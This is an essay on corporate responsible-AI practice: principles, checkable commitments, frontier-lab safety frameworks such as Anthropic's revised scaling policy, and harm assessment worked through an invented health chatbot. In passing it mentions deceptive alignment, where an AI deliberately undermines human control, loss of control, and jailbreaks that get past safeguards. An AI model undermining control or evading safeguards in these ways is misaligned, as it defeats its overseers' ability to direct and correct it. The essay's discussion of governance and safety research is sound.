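# Responsible AI in Practice: How Companies Can Define It, Do It and Be Judged on It

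## What companies have meant by "responsible AI"

Companies, governments and researchers use "responsible AI" to mean efforts to build and sell artificial intelligence without causing avoidable harm. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, defines it as the practices and governance mechanisms meant to make AI systems "safe, fair, and beneficial" and to have them perform as intended. That definition is so wide that it is hard to tell when a company has fallen short. Under a narrower definition, which is easier to test, a company practises responsible AI when it finds, reduces, discloses or avoids foreseeable harm from the AI it builds and sells, even when doing so puts it at some disadvantage.

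### Models, products and the companies behind them

Most current AI starts with a model, a very large mathematical function that a company has fitted to data. A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as a paragraph of text. People use models through products, which combine one or more models with other software. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes MAI-Image-2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Microsoft uses the model in its product Bing Image Creator and also offers it to customers to put into their own products.

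The line between a model and a system is blurry in places. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes this partly to the word "model", which once meant a representation of something in the outside world and fits today's language models poorly. Agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps, also blur it. The European Commission reasons that an agent typically contains a model and counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface.

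Harm can arise from a model itself or from its use in a particular product. A bare model may write a convincing fraudulent email for anyone who asks. The same model inside a hospital's booking service may never receive that request, but it may give a patient bad advice about a dose, which a test of the bare model could easily miss.

Companies divide in a similar way into developers, which build a model or product, and deployers, which use someone else's, as a bank does when it buys a chatbot. Article 3 of the EU AI Act calls the developer a "provider", a term that also covers a firm that commissions AI and sells it under its own name. Many firms are both, and Microsoft's latest rewrite of its internal Responsible AI Standard has one chapter for the company as developer and, for the first time, another for the company as deployer. Each has information the other lacks, since the developer knows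 how it trained and tested the model and the deployer knows who will use it and for what. European law therefore requires providers of general-purpose models to give the firms that build on them documentation of the models' capabilities and limits, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Stanford HAI treats it as an open question whether the companies that develop AI systems or the customers that buy them should be accountable when the systems fail.

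### From principles to safety frameworks

Microsoft drafted its first AI principles in 2016 and formally adopted them in 2018, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). The six principles were fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Google published its principles under pressure in June 2018. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that they followed months of internal debate over Project Maven, for which Google had developed AI that analysed drone footage for the US military. Google set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, and four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know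 about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, also give 2018 as the year when most technology companies began to engage actively with responsible AI.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of AI principles or guidelines, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. The researchers grouped the contents under eleven principles, none of which appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

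The documents agreed less than these counts suggest. A document counted towards "justice and fairness" if it mentioned equality, diversity, accessibility, redress or any of a dozen other ideas. Under each heading, the documents differed on what the principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. Responsibility was among the vaguest principles. Jobin and colleagues found many references to "responsible AI" but few definitions, and the documents placed the responsibility on developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Two of the three authors later extended the work to 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020) and again found agreement on generic principles but sharp disagreement over what to do in practice.

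Companies next gave staff the job of turning principles into routine. Microsoft wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, a rulebook for product teams, in 2019 and revised it in 2022. Progress elsewhere was uneven. *Putting Responsible AI Into Practice*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, drew on interviews with 24 people who did this work in various industries. Most said their companies were reacting to outside pressure, chiefly the fear of bad publicity or legal trouble, and had few measures of whether their efforts succeeded. Critics came to suspect some companies of ethics washing, or using talk of ethics to gain trust without changing what they did.

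In 2023, frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, began publishing safety frameworks to address a different set of risks. These frameworks specify the safeguards required for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic called its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Microsoft published a framework in February 2025, and its 2026 update explains how the company tracks capabilities such as harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people could no longer direct or stop an AI system.

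The two kinds of document draw on two research fields, AI ethics and AI safety, which according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) took formal shape from the mid-2010s. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked whether people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves. AI ethics grew out of social research and applied ethics, and is mainly concerned with bias, accountability and whose interests a system serves. Ethics researchers complain that AI safety diverts money and attention to speculative catastrophes and away from the people whom AI already harms. Engineers on the safety side answer that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to act on when training a model.

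It is harder to say how far apart the fields are. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of the co-authorship links they measured joined researchers from the same side. Yet about half of the 4,564 authors in that network had published work with keywords from both fields, so many researchers don't belong clearly to one side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classed 95.4% of about 3,500 papers as disengaged from the other field. A language model did the scoring, and they partly checked it by hand. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scoring also counts papers that simply don't mention the other field. A paper on filtering noisy data may have had no reason to discuss workplace surveillance. The figure is therefore good evidence that researchers specialise, but weaker evidence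 that the fields are hostile to each other.

Companies use the same label for both traditions. Google's *Responsible AI*, a February 2025 post, announced both a revision of the company's AI principles and a safety framework that now addressed "deceptive alignment", the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control. The revision removed the 2018 pledges on weapons and surveillance, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. A year later, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) still described Google's work as "responsible AI". Google had kept the phrase while changing both the risks it worried about and the uses it promised to refuse, so readers can't infer either from the phrase's appearance on a report.

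### One principle, two opposite policies

Companies can agree on a principle and still act differently. Suppose two banks both accept that AI should be fair, and each uses a model that perfectly predicts repayment to decide on loans for two groups of 100 applicants. In the first group, 60 people would repay. In the second, only 40 would, perhaps because past discrimination left them poorer.

The first bank takes fairness to mean one rule for everybody. It lends to everyone who would repay, which is 60 people in one group and 40 in the other. The second bank takes fairness to mean equal access to credit, so it lends to 50 people in each group. That means turning away 10 people in the first group who would have repaid and lending to 10 in the second who will not. Both banks have followed the principle as written, yet the first can accuse the second of penalising people for the group they belong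 to, and the second can reply that the first is passing on an old injustice.

Any useful model, however accurate, forces the bank to choose between equal approval rates and equal error rates across the two groups. Call the share of a group that would repay *b*, the share of repayers who get a loan *t*, and the share of non-repayers who get one *f*. The group's approval rate is then *bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*. If error rates are equal, *t* and *f* are the same for both groups. With repayment shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the approval rates then match only when 0.6*t* + 0.4*f* = 0.4*t* + 0.6*f*, which requires *t* to equal *f*. Such a model would pick out good borrowers no better than a lottery. Stanford HAI illustrates fairness with a bank that audits its credit model for disparities in both approval rates and error rates, but leaves the choice between them to the bank.

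The two policies also conflict over data. The second bank has to know which group each applicant belongs to, while the first can decline to hold that information and describe this as protecting privacy. Jobin and colleagues found the same conflict in the documents they reviewed, between collecting more diverse data to remove bias and giving people more control over their data. Google conceded part of the difficulty in its 2018 fairness principle, writing that telling fair from unfair bias "is not always simple, and differs across cultures and societies".

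### Four tasks

One way to make the term "responsible AI" less vague is to define it by work that a company either does or fails to do. Four tasks make up much of that work.

Assessing harm means estimating, before release and again afterwards, whom a system could hurt, how, how often and how badly. Interpretability methods are used to find out why a model produced an output or what it represents internally. Using interpretability, in the sense meant here, requires that the findings bear on a decision, such as whether to release the model. Being honest about limits means telling customers and the public where a system fails. Declining harmful uses means that the model refuses certain requests from users and the company turns away certain customers.

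The list has three advantages. It follows the definition closely, since a company that does all four tasks will have looked for harm, acted on what it found, disclosed what remained and stayed out of the worst uses. The tasks also leave evidence that an outsider can ask for: a dated assessment, a release decision that cites an interpretability result, a published account of failures, a contract that went to a competitor. Finally, the list isn't specific to either research tradition. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found both fields working on opaque models, weak governance and malicious use, and both have produced tools for the tasks. Model cards, which state what a model is for and how it performed in tests, come from the ethics field, while safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, appear in the safety literature.

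Interpretability differs from the other three items because it is a method, while they are closer to duties. A company might find the same harms through ordinary testing, and a deployer that rents a model over the internet usually cannot look inside it. The argument for including interpretability is that tests of behaviour cover only the situations someone thought to test. That argument depends on how well interpretability methods work, so the case for including it is weaker than for the other three.

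Google objects to defining responsibility by harm alone. It says responsibility means both reducing risks and helping to improve people's lives, so a company that withholds a useful medical tool has not behaved well merely because nothing went wrong. This is partly right, and it is a reason to count needless refusals and delays against a company. But customers already pay companies for benefits, while the people harmed are often not customers and cannot apply the same financial pressure. If benefits counted towards responsibility, a company could also qualify as responsible by making a popular product.

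Stanford HAI has a longer list of fourteen dimensions in three layers, including data stewardship, human agency, environmental sustainability and people's ability to contest a decision and get redress. This list gives a fuller picture of what people want from AI, but it is also harder to fail, because a company can choose the dimensions on which it does well and because some dimensions conflict. In the same chapter, Stanford HAI cites research in which gains in privacy reduced fairness and gains in safety reduced accuracy, and reports that no framework exists for weighing such trade-offs. The four tasks cover less so that they can be checked, and someone who cares most about redress or human agency could reasonably choose a different list.

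The largest omissions are harms that occur while a company is making AI. A worker who labels violent images for low pay, an author whose book went into the training data without permission, and a household near a data centre that strains the local grid may never use the product. All three harms are foreseeable, so the definition includes them in principle. The four tasks cover them only if the company starts assessing harm well before it has a finished system.

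These subjects have long been peripheral to the discussion. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that labour conditions and the environment feature much more in AI ethics than in AI safety. In the 2019 survey, sustainability appeared in 14 of the 84 documents and solidarity, which mostly concerned job losses and the sharing of AI's gains, in six. European law requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy, which bears on training data, but Szczepanski (2026), in *Gemini*, observed that neither Google's 2026 responsible AI report nor the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude contained an explicit position on copyright. Google covers energy and resources separately in its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026), so a reader who wants to know how much electricity its AI uses has to look outside the responsible AI report.

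## Turning a principle into a commitment that can be checked

A company can promise to do all four tasks in words that no evidence could contradict. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for selling its shares to the public, describes the company's chartered purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's lasting good. The phrase has a legal function, because directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' interests. But two people could study the same year of Anthropic's conduct and disagree about whether the company had fulfilled its purpose, and neither could prove the other wrong.

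A commitment is checkable when a stranger, given the promised evidence, could tell whether the company kept it. A complete commitment has eight parts: an actor, a trigger, an action, a standard, a deadline, evidence, a consequence and a rule for changing the commitment.

### Rewriting a vague promise

A company that sells hospitals a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines might promise on its website to "put patient safety first". It could make a specific person accountable by promising instead that its head of clinical safety will test the chatbot for dangerous advice about doses. She could still test it once in the first year and never again, so the promise also needs a trigger, such as the release of any new version to patients. The trigger should cover versions in which only the underlying model has changed, because a company that rents its model may change nothing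 else when the supplier replaces it.

The company could still release the chatbot after a dreadful result, so it also needs a standard. For example, it could require that fewer than one answer in 1,000 be dangerous, as judged by two pharmacists from outside the company. The test must then be large enough to check that limit. If the chatbot in fact gives dangerous answers one time in 100, ten times the limit, the chance that a 100-question test finds none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, the testers need about 3,000 questions without a single dangerous answer, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%.

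Next come evidence and a deadline. The company should publish the results within a fixed time of the test, not of the release. Otherwise it could test a poor version over and over and publish only the lucky pass. The consequence should cost the company something if it breaks its word, and the rule for changes should stop it from editing the promise after a bad result. The whole then reads:

> Before releasing any new version to patients, even if only the underlying model has changed, the head of clinical safety will test the chatbot on at least 3,000 new questions about doses. Two pharmacists from outside the company will judge the answers. If either finds a dangerous answer, the company will not release that version. It will publish the questions, answers and judgements within 14 days of every test. If it releases a version in breach of this promise, hospitals may cancel their contracts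 without penalty. The company will announce any change to this promise 60 days ahead, with the old wording beside the new, and no change will apply to a version already in testing.

The commitment is much narrower than the original principle. It doesn't cover privacy, for example, or advice that is useless but harmless. Even twenty such commitments would leave gaps, which is a reason to keep the vague principle too, as a guide to cases nobody foresaw.

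Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes at least one goal in something close to this form. In February 2026 the company committed to building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The method had to match or beat all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses, and a report would compare the two. In October Anthropic announced that it had met the goal early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran between April and September. The goal had an action, a standard, a date and evidence, but Anthropic judged its own success and had set no consequence for failure beyond the embarrassment of missing the goal.

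### Limits, rivals and forecasts

Anyone drafting such a promise has to decide how much to leave to judgement. Fixed limits are most useful when a company has a strong motive to reinterpret them. Karnofsky (2026), who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The framework required safeguards that would reliably stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. Many departments had to work to meet that standard, building filters into products, dealing with customers the filters wrongly blocked and deciding on requests for exemptions. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have got as far without a written requirement.

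He also says that the framework's security standard drew effort into controls on how fast data could leave the company's network, and he worries that more ordinary security work suffered. He argues that when a rule seems unreasonable to the staff who must carry it out, they tend to follow its wording and lose sight of its purpose.

A fixed limit also works only if the company can measure the risk. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. A numerical limit therefore suits harms that a company can count, such as wrong doses. Where nobody can yet measure the danger well, it makes more sense to fix the procedure: who must make the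 case for release, who can reject it and when the public sees it.

Choosing between unilateral and conditional promises is harder. An outsider can check a unilateral promise by watching one company. The promise also sends a stronger signal, because the company accepts a burden that its rivals may not. The argument for conditions is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But conditions are hard to verify, and the company usually decides for itself whether they hold.

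Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains two conditional promises to delay development and release. One applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither covers a close race with a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners would probably be greatest. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

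Triggers can also rest on what a company has observed or on what it expects. A trigger based on observed capability leaves data that others can examine. One based on expected capability gives the company time to prepare. It may need that time because safeguards may take months to build, and the research behind a trend is over by the time the trend shows up in test scores. But a forecast is easier to skew than a measurement, in either direction, so a commitment triggered by a forecast should require the company to publish it.

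### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of these ideas because it began as an unusually firm promise. The first version (September 2023) set out "AI Safety Levels", groups of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted on the campaign website *Do not accept*). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable.

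Anthropic's policy had an escape clause in a footnote from the start, as Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version also allowed this when another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic also changed its standards. In October 2024 it replaced tests chosen in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from each threshold, and it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In May 2025 it activated the third level of safeguards and, in the same month, dropped the requirement that this level's security stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of outside users was the more likely danger.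 That may well be right, but a company that narrows a standard in the month it takes effect should expect suspicion. Karnofsky recalls that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such insiders, so it had been unclear even to the people carrying it out.

The major change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated the company's own plans from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it called "not hard commitments", and Risk Reports every three to six months on the dangers of its models.

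Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had shifted their focus from safety regulation to competitiveness, and no company could meet the highest security requirements alone. For the last reason, it cited a report in which the research institute RAND described protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready without stopping development, perhaps for years, or doing something with much the same effect. He thought that would be a mistake while others carried on. Williams and Freund report a further argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause.

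Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, while a report disclosing high risk would attract much less attention. They feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise but not the new reports. They also pointed to commitments that Anthropic could easily have made alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability.

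They were still mildly favourable, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. His arguments are reasonable grounds for making a different promise, but the old policy put the commitment in the main text and the exception in a footnote. If an exception can release a company from its central promise, the company should state it next to that promise.

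Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current policy in December. Set against the eight parts, it looks like this:

| Part | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Actor | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report |
| Trigger | The calendar for regular reports; capability thresholds for stronger measures |
| Action | Publish reports, maintain safeguards and pursue the Roadmap's goals |
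| Standard | Existing safeguards as a minimum; a "strong argument" for safety in the recommendations to the industry |
| Deadline | Three to six months between reports; 30 days to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model |
| Evidence | A public report with redactions, a full copy for at least 200 employees, and outside review in some cases |
| Consequence | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals; no fixed penalty for missing a goal |
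| Rule for change | Board approval after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake; publication by the date of effect |

### A threshold met by expectation

The most closely watched trigger concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July it had rewritten the test, saying the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The new test is met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research and seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

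Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. If more computing power and better algorithms each contribute a factor of three in a normal year, the yearly gain is ninefold. Two such years give 9 × 9, so the doubled rate is 81-fold a year, not 18-fold. One baseline is the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and the other is the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

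On November 10, 2026, in a second amendment to its share-offering documents, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its "overall rate of progress" and its expectations of future models rather than on observations of current ones. Zinner (2026) compared the successive filings in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In October, Anthropic had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and in early November it added that this had already happened. The day before the determination, it had published a document that judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

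Outside evidence made the determination believable but did not settle it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described an independent analysis which found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from Anthropic's unpublished figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97 by mid-July. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

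Anthropic had included expectations in the trigger for cases like this, and it did act before the measurements were conclusive. But it didn't state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its redactions kept METR from passing on forecasts for future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic declared the threshold met, but not whether the declaration was right or should have come sooner.

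The consequences are uncertain too. The policy calls for stronger monitoring of Anthropic's own research, ambitious security projects and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, but it doesn't require a pause. It also requires outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, one that crosses this threshold. Anthropic met the threshold through its overall pace and has not named a model that crosses it, so it is unclear whether this review is required yet. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

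### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic credits its 2023 policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. Both companies revise these documents, and the terms described here come from the 2025 versions.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had the clearest link between trigger and action. A model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needed adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needed them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decided. OpenAI could relax its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it had to judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise, remain more protective than the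 rival and acknowledge the change publicly, so outsiders would at least know about it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 set "critical capability levels" and called for a review of the safety case before the company launched a model that had reached one. Its level for accelerating AI research applied to a model that had already been used to speed up progress substantially, whereas Anthropic's can also be triggered by a forecast. OpenAI's "Critical" level of self-improvement could be met by either an early sign (an AI researcher of superhuman ability) or an observed result (a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the usual time). Google, like Anthropic, warned that it might adopt some safeguards only if others did. All three companies reserved some freedom to respond to rivals, and none gave an outsider the power to impose a penalty.

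### How wording fails

Undefined terms are the most serious problem, because they can leave a promise that looks complete with little meaning. Anthropic's recommendations depend on a "strong argument" for safety, and the company admits that developers may differ widely over what counts as good risk assessment. It would delay a model while it believed it had a "significant lead", but it doesn't say how many months that is. The company can be more exact, since it defines "competitive costs" elsewhere in the same policy as within a factor of five.

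A commitment needs a deadline so that readers can tell whether the company has missed it. Anthropic commits to "work toward a practice" of comprehensive outside review but sets no date, so readers can't tell at what point it would have failed. Its goal for finding jailbreaks had a date, which made it easier to judge, even though Anthropic did the assessment itself.

When a company promises something as "we", no particular person is responsible for keeping the promise, and if it fails, each department can blame another. Anthropic avoids this by making a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for its policy. However, the officer also has considerable power to interpret that policy. Complaints about the officer can go to a member of the board.

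An unannounced change to a commitment is the hardest failure for an outsider to notice. Google removed its pledge on weapons during a general rewrite of its principles. Anthropic does better than most, with a public change log and marked-up comparisons for each of the four revisions from April to July 2026. But its rules still allow it to publish a change on the day it takes effect, and its list of versions showed no marked-up comparison for the February rewrite, the most important revision. Williams and Freund noticed that the rewrite had dropped radiological and nuclear risks, found no explanation in the policy, and could only guess that Anthropic no longer thought these risks were likely to cause a catastrophe.

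## Assessing harm before and after release

A harm assessment identifies the harms a company should test for, such as dangerous advice about doses from a hospital chatbot. The assessors describe the system and its intended use, list the people it affects and the ways it could harm them, and estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. They then choose safeguards and decide whether the risk that remains, called the residual risk, is acceptable. After release, they monitor the system and reassess it when something changes.

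Suppose a company plans to release a chatbot that answers health questions from the general public. (The product is invented, and so are all the figures for it.)

### From intended use to a list of harms

"Answering health questions" is too broad a use of a chatbot to assess, because explaining a diagnosis carries quite different dangers from helping someone decide whether to go to hospital. Teams that fill in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* therefore list each intended use separately and answer the same set of questions for each, beginning with how well the system would solve its intended problem. That first question deserves care, because if the chatbot is no better than a printed leaflet at helping people decide about hospital, there is little benefit to weigh against any harm.

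The description should also record the assessors' assumptions, for example that every user will see the right emergency number for their country. Unwritten assumptions are hard to check, and one false assumption can invalidate the rest of the assessment.

The list of affected people should go well beyond the users. Microsoft drew on *Value Sensitive Design*, a book by Batya Friedman and David Hendry, for the distinction between direct stakeholders, who use a system, and indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. The health chatbot's indirect stakeholders include a baby whose father types in her symptoms, and the hospital staff who deal with needless emergency visits. The baby isn't counted as a user, and she can't correct her father or complain about the answer.

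Some harms occur when a system fails, such as when a chatbot tells a person having a heart attack to rest. Others occur when it works as designed. A chatbot that answers every question, even at three in the morning, may worsen a user's anxiety about their health. An assessment should also cover foreseeable misuse, such as a person with an eating disorder asking how to lose weight without anyone noticing, or a controlling husband reading his wife's conversations.

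*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) reports that development teams have trouble even starting an impact assessment and need guidance throughout. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* marks some parts of the assessment as teamwork, including the lists of stakeholders and harms. This is sensible because a nurse or an interpreter will think of harms that a programmer would miss. *Taking a Responsible Approach to AI*, a guide from BSR, a group that advises businesses on sustainability, says companies should look for cumulative harms as well as those of a single product. For example, a chatbot that sends a few extra people to hospital has a small effect on its own, but a dozen such chatbots could fill a waiting room.

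### Estimating one harm

One item on the list is that the chatbot wrongly reassures someone who needs urgent care. In a year, 2% of its 1,000,000 users ask about an urgent symptom, which is 20,000 people. The chatbot wrongly reassures 3% of them, or 600. Of those, 10% act on the answer and stay at home, which makes 60, and 20% of the 60 suffer serious harm:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 12 people a year

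That figure is less certain than it looks. If each of the four rates could be half or double the estimate, the true number could be as low as 12 ÷ 2⁴ = 0.75 or as high as 12 × 2⁴ = 192. If each rate is equally likely to be half or double the estimate, independently of the others, each extreme has a probability of only 1 in 16, because all four errors must be in the same direction. But the average over all the possibilities is 12 × 1.25⁴, or about 29, because doubling a rate adds more than halving it takes away. In that case, a company that reported 12 as its expected harm would be understating it by more than half.

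Even a range this wide can help the company decide what to measure. Before release, doctors can grade the chatbot's answers to realistic questions to test the 3% figure. Knowing that rate exactly would narrow the range to between 1.5 and 96. The share of people who act on a bad answer is harder to measure because it depends on what they do after they close the chatbot.

The average error rate also doesn't show which users get the bad answers. Suppose 10% of the urgent questions, or 2,000, are not in English, and the chatbot gets 9% of those wrong. That accounts for 180 of the 600 errors, and the other 420 come from 18,000 questions in English, an error rate of about 2.3%. People who write in another language are therefore nearly four times as likely to receive false reassurance. A company that tested only in English would miss this difference and publish an error rate below the true average.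 Even a random sample of 1,000 urgent questions would contain only about 100 in other languages, perhaps with just a handful in each, so testers need to deliberately collect extra questions from small groups.

Some harms, such as humiliation or a loss of privacy, are much harder to count. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, set out a method for EU-funded researchers, though it is not official EU guidance. Rijo (2026) explained in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that assessors rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four-level scales. They give no numerical scores and do not average across rights, so better access to health care cannot cancel out discrimination. But one assessor may use "medium" to mean 12 injuries and another to mean 192, and later evidence can hardly prove either wrong. Companies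 should publish a number with a range for harms they can count and keep verbal ratings for the rest.

### Safeguards, release and monitoring

The cheapest safeguard is a warning under every answer, but it is probably also the weakest, because a frightened person may not read it. The company could have the chatbot give a fixed instruction to seek urgent help whenever someone mentions chest pain. That would prevent some false reassurance, but it would also send more people to hospital unnecessarily. The assessors therefore have to estimate all the harms again with each safeguard in place.

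Lowering the chatbot's error rate in other languages to the English rate would also help. It would cut errors from 600 to about 467, and the number of people seriously harmed each year from 12 to about nine. The company could also avoid those errors by refusing to answer in other languages, but some of the people left without an answer may be those who find it hardest to see a doctor.

Deciding whether nine serious injuries a year are acceptable takes judgment as well as arithmetic. The company may reasonably point out that some of the nine would have stayed at home anyway, and that the chatbot sends other people to hospital in time. It should produce evidence for both claims, and neither excuses an error it could have fixed cheaply. The company should also name who is responsible for the decision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*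 (2026) advises providers of general-purpose models on assigning such responsibility.

After release, the company can't rely on complaints. Nine injuries among a million users are easy to miss, and the injured people may never learn that the chatbot was wrong. The wrong answers are about 50 times as common as the injuries, so they are much easier to find. Doctors could review a random sample of urgent conversations each month, plus extra conversations in less common languages. If they found an error rate of 6% instead of 3%, the estimate of serious harm would double, and the company should reconsider the release.

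A new country, a new use or a new underlying model should also prompt a reassessment. The 2022 version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard required teams to complete an impact assessment early and get it approved before development started. They then had to update it at least once a year, whenever they added an intended use, and before each new release stage. An early assessment is useful because the design is still easy to change, but it consists mostly of guesses, since most of the evidence can only come with later updates.

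### How four frameworks handle the steps

Three public frameworks include much the same steps as Microsoft's procedure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping starts with describing the system and ends with a first estimate of how likely and how large its effects are. Measuring covers tests, and managing covers safeguards, the decision to go ahead and monitoring. Governing, which includes deciding who is responsible, continues throughout the other three.

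ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO, 2025) is a standard for assessing how an AI system and its foreseeable applications may affect individuals, groups and society. It includes guidance on when to do an assessment, what to document and how to fit the assessment into a company's wider risk management.

Guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, starts with the company instead of the AI system. *What Companies Need to Know About the OECD's New Guidance* (Bradley, 2026) describes six voluntary steps, from making policy commitments to putting right any harm done. The steps apply across the whole value chain, from a company's suppliers to its customers, so in principle they cover data labellers and others whom an assessment of a finished product would overlook.

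AusNCP, the Australian government's contact point for the OECD's business guidelines, wrote in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the OECD's text is the most comprehensive AI risk management guidance available. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that had lobbied for a stronger version, found the final text useful but was disappointed that it left out many human and environmental risks.

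| | Microsoft | NIST | ISO | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Each intended use of a system | The context in which people will use a system | A system and its foreseeable applications | The company and its value chain |
| People counted | Direct and indirect stakeholders | Individuals, groups, organisations and society | Individuals, groups and society | Anyone harmed along the value chain |
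| Decision on risk | Reviewers approve before development starts | The company sets its own tolerance | The company sets its own tolerance | The company deals with the most severe and likely harms first |
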